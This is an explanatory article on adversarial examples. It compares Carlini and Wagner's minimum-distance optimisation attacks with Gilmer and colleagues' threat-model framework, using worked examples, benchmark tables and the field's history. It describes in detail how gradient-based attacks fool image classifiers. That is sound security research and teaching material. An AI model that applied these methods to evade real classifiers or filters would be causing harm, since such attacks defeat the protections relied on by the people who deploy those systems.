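# Adversarial Examples as a Security Problem: Gilmer et al. (2018) Compared with Carlini and Wagner's Optimisation Approach

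## What an adversarial example is and why two definitions were in use

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model make a mistake. Spammers produce them when they pad an advertisement with innocent words to get it past a filter. Researchers produce them by changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, so that an image recognition program mislabels the picture as an ostrich. The study of adversarial examples is part of adversarial machine learning, a field that also covers tampering with training data and stealing models or private records.

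The spam email need not resemble any earlier email, so long as it still sells the product, whereas the altered photograph is remarkable only because it still looks like the original. Researchers differed on whether to make that resemblance part of the definition of an adversarial example, and the choice affects what counts as a defence. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) includes it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) does not, and argues that most defences against slightly altered images address no specific security concern.

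### How a classifier turns an image into a label

Both papers deal mainly with classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network takes an image as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image. From x it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users of the network treat as probabilities. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", logits of 4 and 2 become 88% and 12%, and the network's answer is "cat". The answer changes to "dog" if the image is altered so that the "dog" logit exceeds the "cat" logit.

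To raise a chosen score, the attacker mainly uses the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel value changes. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the procedure. The attacker takes a picture of an airplane, works out which direction of change makes "cat" more probable, and changes the picture slightly in that direction. Changing one value has almost no effect, but a modest colour photograph has about 150,000 values. If each change adds 0.0001 to the "cat" logit, together they add 15, provided the score responds roughly in proportion.

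Developers usually judge a classifier by its test error, the share of held-out test examples it gets wrong. Test error predicts later performance only if later inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the test set. According to Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an attacker can break this assumption by submitting unusual inputs that the source would rarely produce, or by finding one input the model gets wrong and sending it repeatedly. A model with 1% test error fails every time against an attacker who can keep reusing such an input.

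### How researchers measure a change

The change that an attacker adds to an input is a perturbation, written δ. Its size depends on the measure, and the literature mostly uses three, all from the family of L_p norms. L_0 counts the altered pixels. L_2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L_∞ is the largest change to any single value. An image with only two pixels, valued 0.2 and 0.5, is enough to show that they disagree:

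| Change | L_0 | L_2 | L_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.3 to the first pixel and 0.4 to the second | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Add 0.5 to the second pixel only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first change is larger than the second under L_0, smaller under L_∞, and the same size under L_2. Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each norm. They wrote that no distance measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, and they declined to say which was best.

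### What an attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with a face recognition lock. The door stays shut if the system mistakes the intruder for a random stranger, so the intruder needs the system to identify them as someone who has access.

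Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including every parameter, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, though researchers have used the term for different amounts of access, and Goodfellow asks them to specify how much they mean. Inputs that fool one model often fool another, so a black-box attacker can still use gradients by training a substitute model, attacking it, and sending the resulting inputs to the real target.

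A threat model describes the goals, knowledge and abilities of the attacker that a defence is supposed to withstand. The term comes from computer security, as does the older of the two lines of work on adversarial examples.

### The security strand, from 2004

Adversarial examples were studied in spam filtering before they were studied in neural networks for images, and the timeline that Goodfellow (2017) presented in a talk begins there. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Every alteration to an email costs the adversary something, and getting the email through brings a gain. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of alterations that makes the filter classify the email as "not spam", and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. So the idea of searching for a minimal change was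 there from the start, but the spammer minimises their own cost, and the altered email's resemblance to the original matters only as far as it affects that cost. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will not alter an email so far that it no longer helps to sell anything.

Their adversary knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter by probing it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, then classified attacks on learning systems in general, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. They distinguished attacks that corrupt the training data from those that do not affect training, and attacks that let intrusions through from those that cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. They also used the word "targeted",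 but to mean an attack focused on one or a few inputs, whatever the wrong label. The word still has both meanings, which can confuse anyone who reads both literatures.

Much of this early work concerned linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and some researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist attack. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe a 2013 study by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov of a detector for malicious PDF files. The most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. But their attack was suited to linear models. The same year, they worked with Biggio, Corona and colleagues on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted 2017), which instead used the gradient of the classifier's score to evade nonlinear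 detectors, including neural networks.

Biggio and colleagues' formulation is close to the one later used in deep learning. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the x with the lowest "malicious" score, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where d is a measure of distance. The formulation differs from the later work in two ways. First, d was meant to reflect the effort of the manipulation, for example the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning. Second, their attacker uses the whole distance allowance to get a confident error rather than stopping at the first x that the classifier gets wrong, because a defender could catch that x by moving the decision threshold a little.

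### The deep learning strand, from 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the subject while trying to understand what deep networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, the team looked for the smallest changes to an image that would alter its label and expected them to be meaningful, such as a different background or a reshaped object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

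Their procedure takes an image x and any wrong label l, and seeks the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m,

where f is the classifier, m the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. In words, they sought the closest image that the network labels l. The exact problem is hard, so they solved it approximately, and on every network they studied they managed to find a close, misclassified image for each sample. In their best-known demonstration a network called AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

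Random noise reduces accuracy far less than perturbations found by optimisation. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Many of the digits altered this way were also misclassified by models other than the one they were made for, though the rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

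Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem as deep networks, which spam researchers already knew. Security and deep learning researchers had little contact at first. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field from 2014 and rediscovered things that security researchers had already found.

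### Two definitions

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for correctly classified images that an imperceptibly small perturbation causes the network to misclassify. The restriction to small perturbations was reasonable, since they had discovered that perturbations this small could cause errors. As the term spread, some authors kept the restriction, others dropped it, and some did both. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2017), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, defined an adversarial example as an input "modified very slightly" to cause a misclassification. The same group's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2017) described adversarial examples as "malicious inputs designed to fool machine learning models", without limiting the size of the modification.

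Gilmer and colleagues took their broad definition from a February 2017 OpenAI post, co-written by Goodfellow, which describes an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed" to cause a model to make a mistake. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, later explained what this definition implies. An adversarial example need not be based on a clean original. A phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag qualifies because Goodfellow deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse the model. The model's output is judged against the right answer, which human perception only approximates. The attack also need not succeed, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and nobody could measure progress.

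*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the narrow definition, describing an adversarial example as a "naturally-looking input" that results from a small perturbation of a real example. Since the broad definition includes the narrow one, it is clearest to use "adversarial example" for the broad sense and "small-perturbation example" for the special case.

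Under the narrow definition, a model that withstands every small perturbation has no adversarial examples left, but under the broad one it has blocked only one kind, and an attacker may have others. Hidden voice commands, which Carlini had helped to develop, count as adversarial examples under only the broad definition. They are sounds that a phone interprets as instructions while people nearby hear only noise. Carlini and Wagner say in a footnote that these commands are not, strictly speaking, adversarial examples, because they do not resemble an original input. Gilmer and colleagues discuss them as an attack that fits their definition.

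### The two papers

Carlini and Wagner, both at the University of California, Berkeley, released their paper in 2016 and presented it in 2017 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. They asked how to tell whether a defence works. They tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Its proponents had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Using a better search for small perturbations, Carlini and Wagner defeated it on 100% of images, and they proposed their attacks as a benchmark for future defences.

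Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow, David Andersen and George Dahl of Google Brain, with Ryan Adams of Princeton, released their paper in July 2018. By then dozens of papers had proposed defences against small perturbations and described these defences as improvements in security. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers such defences would stop. They criticise those papers but exempt the older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, as well as research that studies small perturbations for reasons other than security.

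Carlini and Wagner are security researchers, and Gilmer and colleagues rely on their demonstrations that published defences fail, so this is not a quarrel between mathematicians who ignore attackers and practitioners who understand them. Gilmer and colleagues also thank Carlini for comments in their acknowledgements. Goodfellow co-wrote both the 2013 paper that made small perturbations famous and the 2018 paper that questioned their relevance to security.

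Carlini and Wagner also have a section headed "Threat Model", in which they mention self-driving cars, malware and voice commands, and assume the attacker has complete access to the network. They then consider how much distortion the attacker must add. For images, they measure distortion with L_p norms because earlier researchers treated these as reasonable approximations of human perception. They don't explain why someone attacking a car would need to keep the distortion small.

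## How Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change that fools a classifier

Carlini and Wagner start from the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013, but they let the distance D be the L_0, L_2 or L_∞ norm of the change. For an image x with n pixel values and a wrong label t of the attacker's choosing, find the perturbation δ that solves

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n,

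where C(x + δ) is the label that the network gives the altered image. They consider only targeted attacks, since an attacker who is content with any wrong label can run a targeted attack against each label in turn and keep the closest result.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose the image has two pixels and the network has two labels. The logit of the current label exceeds the logit of the target by

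g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.

The image is x = (0.5, 0.5), so g = 1.5 + 2 − 3 = 0.5, and the attacker has to bring g down to 0. (At exactly 0 the labels tie, which Carlini and Wagner's formulation counts as a success.)

Each unit of darkening lowers g by 3 for the first pixel and by 4 for the second. Under L_2 the attacker should darken the first and second pixels in the ratio 3 to 4, which takes the image to the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3 by the shortest route. Under L_∞ only the largest change counts, so the attacker should darken both pixels equally, which lowers g by 7 for every unit of change. Under L_0 only the number of changed pixels counts, and changing one is enough.

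| Norm | A smallest change δ | New image | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_2 | (−0.06, −0.08) | (0.44, 0.42) | 0.1 |
| L_∞ | (−0.071, −0.071) | (0.429, 0.429) | 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071 |
| L_0 | (0, −0.125) | (0.5, 0.375) | 1 pixel |

The L_0 answer is not unique. Darkening only the first pixel, by 0.167, works as well.

### Replacing the label with a score

The example is easy because g has a simple formula. In a real network, the boundary between two labels is a curved surface in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nobody can write down a useful equation for it. The attacker can only compute the network's outputs and their gradients. A tiny change to the image almost never changes the label, so the label's gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the attacker can't use gradient descent on it directly.

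Carlini and Wagner replace the label condition with a function f that varies smoothly enough to follow, chosen so that f(x + δ) ≤ 0 exactly when the network answers t. They then move f out of the constraints and into the quantity to minimise:

minimise ‖δ‖_p + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n.

The constant c > 0 sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and getting the label wrong. Optimisation textbooks call this approach Lagrangian relaxation, and Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, still uses it to distinguish Carlini and Wagner's attack from attacks with a hard limit on δ.

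In the two-pixel example, let f be g wherever g is positive and 0 elsewhere, and use the squared L_2 norm, as Carlini and Wagner do in their L_2 attack. While g is still positive, the minimum is where the gradients of the two terms cancel, at 2δ = −c · (3, 4). This gives δ = −(c/2) · (3, 4), which lowers g by 12.5c. With c = 0.02, δ is (−0.03, −0.04), g is still 0.25, and the attack fails. To succeed, the attack must lower g by 0.5, so the smallest c that works is 0.04, which gives δ = (−0.06, −0.08), as in the table. A larger c gives the same answer here, because f is 0 beyond the line and going further only adds distance. Squaring the norm helps because, with the plain length, the best δ would be zero for every c below 0.2, and trying those values would provide no information.

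### Seven candidate objectives

Many functions could serve as f, and Carlini and Wagner tried seven. They tested each on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The table gives the average L_2 distance and the success rate when the target was a wrong label picked at random. A superscript plus means that negative values become 0.

| Objective | What it measures | Mean L_2 distance | Success |
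|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | cross-entropy loss for the target, shifted by a constant | 4.35 | 100% |
| f_2 | (highest other probability − target's probability)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f_3 | a smoothed f_2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f_4 | (0.5 − target's probability)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
| f_5 | a logarithm of the target's probability, adjusted by constants | 3.58 | 100% |
| f_6 | (highest other logit − target's logit)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
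| f_7 | a smoothed f_6 | 3.53 | 100% |

The table describes f_1 and f_5 in words because the printed formulas seem to contain slips. The formula for f_1 has the wrong sign, and the one for f_5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The means cover only successful attacks, so the 3.22 for f_2 describes the easier 44% of cases and does not make f_2 better than f_6. Carlini and Wagner chose f_6, which succeeded every time.

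Their explanation starts from a measurement of the target's logit along a straight line from each original image to its adversarial example. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns a straight line in logits into an S-shaped curve in probabilities, which is nearly flat at the start. If the target's logit is 14 below the highest, for instance, its probability is about one in a million, and a small step towards the target hardly changes that. An objective built on the probability therefore needs an enormous c before the search moves at all, and the average c that worked for f_4 was about a million. Once the search reaches the steeper part of the curve, the same c makes gradient descent move quickly towards the target label without keeping the distance small. A difference of logits has roughly the same slope all the way, so one value of c suits the whole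 path.

Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to a label. Earlier attacks mostly used it. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven objectives, though their own figures don't quite support that. Cross-entropy succeeded on every image, with about 25% more distortion than f_6, while f_2, f_3 and f_4 failed on about half. They also report a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst objectives, which matches the gap between f_6 and f_4 in one set-up (2.18 against 6.52, for the easiest wrong label with clipped pixel values). Cross-entropy probably avoids the failures of f_2, f_3 and f_4 because the logarithm of a tiny probability changes about as fast as the logits do.

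The case against cross-entropy is stronger for untargeted attacks, which usually try to raise the loss on the correct label. If the network gives that label a probability close to 1, the loss is close to 0 and almost flat. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) credits Carlini and Wagner with noticing that vanishing gradients can make attacks that use this loss fail.

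### Finding c

For a real network, the attacker has to find c by trying different values. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack with f_6 on MNIST, using values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary, which an oversized c did not do in the two-pixel example.

They therefore search for the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. In their test of the objectives, they halved the range 20 times per image and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each c, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for every variable. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions, but more slowly. The smallest working c did not always give the smallest distance, but the result was within 5% of the best obtainable from any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

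### Keeping the result a valid image

Gradient descent can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. One remedy, projected gradient descent, clips the values back into range after every step, but this interferes with optimisers such as Adam that carry information from one step to the next. Another remedy clips only the copy of the values that goes into f. A pixel can then drift far outside the range and get stuck there because its gradient is zero.

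Carlini and Wagner's own attack uses a change of variables. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and never leaves that interval, so they write each new pixel value as

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

and search over w, which can be any number. The result is always valid. In the two-pixel example the search starts at w = (0, 0), which gives (0.5, 0.5), and ends near w = (−0.121, −0.161), which gives (0.44, 0.42). With f_6 the choice between these methods made little difference. The average distance for a random target was 3.47 with tanh, 4.11 with clipping inside f and 3.41 with projection, so projection was marginally the best.

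An ordinary image file also stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The search allows fractional values, so the attacker rounds at the end, which can undo a very small change. In the example, 0.44 and 0.42 correspond to 112.2 and 107.1, which round to 112 and 107. On this scale the attack works if 3x₁ + 4x₂ is at most 765. The rounded values give 3 × 112 + 4 × 107 = 764, so it still works. If the first pixel were 113, the sum would be 767 and the attack would fail. When rounding makes an attack fail, Carlini and Wagner repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this never failed. The success rates they report are for rounded images. Earlier researchers could mostly ignore rounding because their changes were much larger.

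### Asking for more than a bare mistake

As it stands, f_6 rewards the attacker only until the target label draws level. The final version adds a parameter κ:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)_i : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)_t , −κ ),

where x′ is the altered image and Z(x′)_i is its logit for label i. Now the objective keeps falling until the target leads every other label by κ. With κ = 0.5 in the two-pixel example, g has to drop to −0.5, which doubles the distance to 0.2 and the smallest working c to 0.08. Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 when they want the smallest change. They raise it when they want an example that is likely to fool a second network too, which was one of the two ways they broke defensive distillation.

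### The L_2, L_0 and L_∞ attacks

The L_2 attack searches for the w that minimises the squared L_2 distance plus c · f. Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The attack therefore restarts from several random points around the original image, none further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

Gradient descent cannot minimise the L_0 norm directly, because the count of altered pixels stays constant while a pixel changes and drops only when one returns exactly to its original value. Carlini and Wagner instead eliminate pixels one at a time. They run the L_2 attack on all the pixels, use the gradient to estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering f, freeze the least useful pixel at its original value, and run the attack again on the rest. Each run starts from the previous solution, which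 saves a lot of time. They stop when the L_2 attack fails. In the two-pixel example, the first run gives (−0.06, −0.08). The first pixel accounts for 0.18 of the fall in g and the second for 0.32, so the first pixel is frozen. The next run darkens the second pixel alone, by 0.125. Freezing that pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the answer is one pixel. The result is minimal in the sense that the attack cannot drop another pixel from it, though a different and smaller set may exist.

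The L_∞ norm is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the gradient penalises only the first. The next step shrinks the first and lets the second grow past it, the step after that does the reverse, and the search oscillates without progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ, so that all the large changes shrink together. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and repeat. In the two-pixel example, 25 reductions bring τ to 0.0718, just above the true minimum of 0.0714. The attack fails at the next value, 0.0646, and the search ends.

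For both of these attacks they find c by starting with a very low value and doubling it until the attack succeeds.

### Distortion compared with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on 1,000 images from each of three collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) works under L_0 and greedily adds pixels to the set it alters, whereas Carlini and Wagner's L_0 attack removes pixels from that set. DeepFool, an untargeted L_2 attack, treats the boundaries between labels as flat, steps towards the solution of that simpler problem and repeats. The fast gradient sign method raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount ε, depending on the gradient, and iterative gradient sign does this in many small steps. The table gives mean distances,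 and the success rate where that was below 100%.

| Norm | Attack | Wrong label | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0 | Carlini and Wagner | random | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L_0 | JSMA, better of two versions | random | 45 | 58 | failed |
| L_2 | Carlini and Wagner | easiest | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L_2 | DeepFool | easiest | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L_∞ | Carlini and Wagner | random | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
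| L_∞ | Iterative gradient sign | random | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L_∞ | Fast gradient sign | random | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

In the two-pixel example, DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method would also find the exact minimum, because the boundary is a straight line. On real networks, Carlini and Wagner's L_0 and L_2 attacks found much smaller changes than earlier attacks did. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it compares pairs of pixel values, and one step would have taken about 2^36 operations. Carlini and Wagner's L_0 attack changed an average of 410 pixels on ImageNet, about 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% on MNIST.

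The gap between Carlini and Wagner's attack and earlier attacks is smaller under L_∞. For the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign needed a change of 0.0078 and their attack needed 0.0092, an exception to their statement that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks for every norm and dataset. On ImageNet, their attack's average change was 0.004 for the easiest label, 0.006 for a random label and 0.01 for the label the network considered least likely. One brightness step out of 255 is about 0.004, so only the easiest-label average fits their statement that they could obtain any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

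The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, which also lowers the average distances for the easiest label. An image that the network already misclassifies needs no change, so about a fifth of the distances in those averages are zero.

The better results took more computation. The L_2 and L_∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than their predecessors, though none of the attacks needed more than a few minutes per image.

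The method works from any starting image, even an all-black one. JSMA's inventors had altered an all-black image to make the network classify it as each of the ten digits, and reported that a person could recognise several of them. Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their stronger attacks and could not recognise any. JSMA's digits were recognisable only because it changed more pixels than necessary.

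A distance found in this way is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the search finds one at L_2 distance 0.33, there could still be another at 0.2. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound, and Carlini and Wagner note that all previous attempts at one had relied on approximations.

### Minimum distance or fixed budget

Many researchers pose the problem the other way round, with a fixed limit on the change, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013:

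maximise loss(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call these fixed-budget attacks and Carlini and Wagner's kind minimum-norm attacks. The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, which moves the image back to within ε of the original after each step.

In the two-pixel example, an attacker with an L_∞ budget of 0.05 can darken each pixel by 0.05. This lowers g by 0.35, to 0.15, and the attack fails. With a budget of 0.08, g falls by 0.56, to −0.06, and the attack succeeds. These two attempts show only that 0.05 is too little and 0.08 is enough, and the successful one produces an image slightly past the boundary. A minimum-distance attack finds the threshold, 0.071, and produces an image on the boundary. A fixed-budget attack is easier to compute because it needs no constant c and has only one quantity to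 improve.

Over a whole test set, a fixed-budget attack gives a success rate at the chosen ε. A minimum-distance attack gives a distance for each image, and researchers usually condense these into a mean or median. The full list of distances is more informative because it can be used to calculate the success rate at any ε, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to be run again for each one. For example, if the smallest changes that fool the classifier on five correctly classified images are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.20, it still gets four of the five right against an attacker with ε = 0.03, two with ε = 0.06 and one with ε = 0.10.

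Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with a standard set of attacks at a range of L_2 budgets (ε). Seventeen of the models moved by at least five places depending on the budget. A ranking of defences at a single ε can therefore depend a good deal on which ε is chosen.

A researcher can also use a fixed-budget attack as a minimum-distance attack by varying ε. Carlini and Wagner did this with the two gradient sign methods to obtain the distances in their comparison. Cinà and colleagues use ten runs per image. Under L_∞, they start at ε = 1/255, double it until the attack succeeds, and then bisect. In the two-pixel example, the attack would fail at 16/255 and succeed at 32/255, and the four remaining runs would narrow the answer to 19/255, or 0.0745.

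### Minimum-distance attacks since 2017

By the 2020s researchers had dozens of attacks to choose from, and each new one came with experiments in which it beat the others. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Cinà and colleagues presented a comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks under equal conditions. They allowed each attack up to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward passes (to compute the output) and backward passes (to compute the gradient) separately. For each image they took the smallest change any attack found, and they scored each attack by how close it came to this across all values of ε. Scores could range from 0, for an attack that never succeeded within the relevant range, to 100%, for one that always found the smallest known change.

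Carlini and Wagner's L_2 attack still did well on some models and badly on others. For each of the five CIFAR-10 models, the table shows the score of the attack's best implementation next to the best score of any attack.

| Model | Carlini and Wagner, L_2 | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Trained on adversarial examples, to generalise to unseen attacks | 95.2% | 98.0% |
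| Trained on adversarial examples, with additional data | 95.5% | 98.4% |
| Defence that makes gradients misleading | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Defence with provable guarantees | 60.3% | 88.7% |

Twenty searches of 10,000 steps, at two passes per step, would take this attack 400,000 passes, so Cinà and colleagues had to cut the number of steps to fit their limit of 2,000 passes. The scores therefore show how well the attack does with few passes, and are little guide to what it can find with unlimited time. Its L_∞ version did much worse. The weaker implementation averaged 62.5%, among the five lowest scores under that norm, while the best L_∞ attack averaged 97.6%.

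The results of Carlini and Wagner's L_2 attack depended as much on the code as on the method. On the undefended model, five implementations scored from 65.3% to 96.0%. Anyone who tested a defence with the weakest implementation would have overestimated its robustness.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) name four attacks that consistently performed best: σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD. Almost all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size no longer determines the step length, and they take shorter steps as the search goes on. Several newer attacks also avoid the slow search for c. They keep a radius for each image, shrinking it after a success and enlarging it after a failure, and so look for the minimum in a single run.

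Carlini and Wagner's point about the objective has lasted better than their search procedure. Cinà and colleagues list three losses that most attacks now use, including the difference of logits and a rescaled version of it. On ImageNet under L_∞, an implementation of APGD with the rescaled version scored 97%, while the original APGD code, which used cross-entropy, scored 39.1%. The two programs may differ in other ways, but the gap is in the direction one would expect from the 2016 experiments.

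No attack found the smallest known change every time, so the current approach is to combine several. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from a pool of seven minimum-norm methods, which no longer includes Carlini and Wagner's, and kept the closest result for each image. They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks used to score models in the best-known public ranking of robust models. With 12,000 passes per image, and judged over all values of ε, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models under L_2 and on 10 of 13 under L_∞. At the standard L_2 budget, one ImageNet model still classified 20.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under L_∞ at the standard budget, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on average, so the fixed-budget form is still competitive when ε is chosen in advance.

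Even an exact minimum would describe only one aspect of a change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) studies attacks under the L_1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. In the two-pixel example, the smallest L_1 change alters only the second pixel, and attacks under this norm tend to make large changes to a few pixels. Shirian and colleagues limited how far any single value could move but kept the total budget the same. On ordinary models, the attacks typically kept 97% of their success although the largest change to any value fell by 80%, so two successful perturbations of the same L_1 size can look quite different.

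All these distances are still upper bounds, as they were in 2016. Scionis and colleagues measure each attack against the best result in their own pool, which contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, and they warn that this comparison is unreliable for defences that hide or distort the gradient. They conclude from the bound that a developer can reject a new defence if it does worse than the old one after an attack that uses little computation, because more searching can lower the estimate of a model's robustness but never raise it. A good result after such an attack doesn't show that the new defence is better.

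## How Gilmer and colleagues describe the attacker and the rules

Gilmer and colleagues start with the attacker, whereas Carlini and Wagner start with an image and a wrong label and look for the smallest change that makes a model give the image that label. Gilmer and colleagues treat an adversarial example as a move in a game between a defender, who uses a trained model to make predictions, and an attacker, who submits inputs that the model may get wrong. The rules of the game state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and nobody can say whether a defence works without them.

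The defender doesn't have to use a neural network. A spammer can also fool a hand-written filter, and a disguise can fool a human guard. Gilmer and colleagues concentrate on learned models because important applications rely on them, and because the models can fail in ways that neither past experience nor test error predicts.

### The parts of the game

The attacker tries to cause a labelling error, and the attack may be targeted or untargeted. If the attacker could get what they want more easily without causing one, Gilmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the game leaves out something important about the system's security. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access to black-box access with a limited number of queries.

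The action space is the set of inputs that the attacker can submit. It is closely tied to the starting point, which is the original input that the attacker perturbs. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between attackers who choose this input, attackers who receive it at random, and attackers who have no original input.

Tools and the physical world limit the attacker further, and Gilmer and colleagues treat these limits separately. Someone who uses make-up or a mask to fool a face recognition system in a sense starts from their own face, but this matters only if the defender saw the undisguised face first. Otherwise, the attacker needs the result to look like a real person, however much it differs from their own face.

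The remaining parts are the order of moves and whether play repeats. The defender may commit to a model first, and the attacker then responds. Alternatively, the attacker may first commit to a way of producing inputs, and the defender then trains a model to cope with them, which is a great advantage for the defender. The game may end after one round or go on for years, as it has between spammers and the developers of spam filters.

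### What makes a threat model useful

Gilmer and colleagues want a threat model to be well defined and clearly stated, with attacker goals inspired by real systems. Anyone who cites security as the reason for studying a set of rules should be able to describe at least one convincing situation in which those rules apply. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add that even research with no security motive should state its threat model, because without one, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

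The threat model should also be non-trivial, meaning that neither side has a practical method that always succeeds. An attacker who may submit only images that the model is known to classify correctly can do no damage, and one who can overwrite the model's output wins however good the classifier is. Researchers would learn nothing useful about classifiers by studying either game.

### Five action spaces

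Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that a person cannot detect | A photograph with pixel changes too faint to see |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
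| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that a guard takes for an ordinary face |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that has the required content or does the required job | A spam email in any wording that advertises the product |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Whatever a thief holds up to the camera of a stolen phone |

Only the two kinds of perturbation have a starting point that the attacker cannot choose. Someone who pirates a boxing match has to show that match, but a troll who wants to post any obscene picture can keep trying different ones until the filter misses one.

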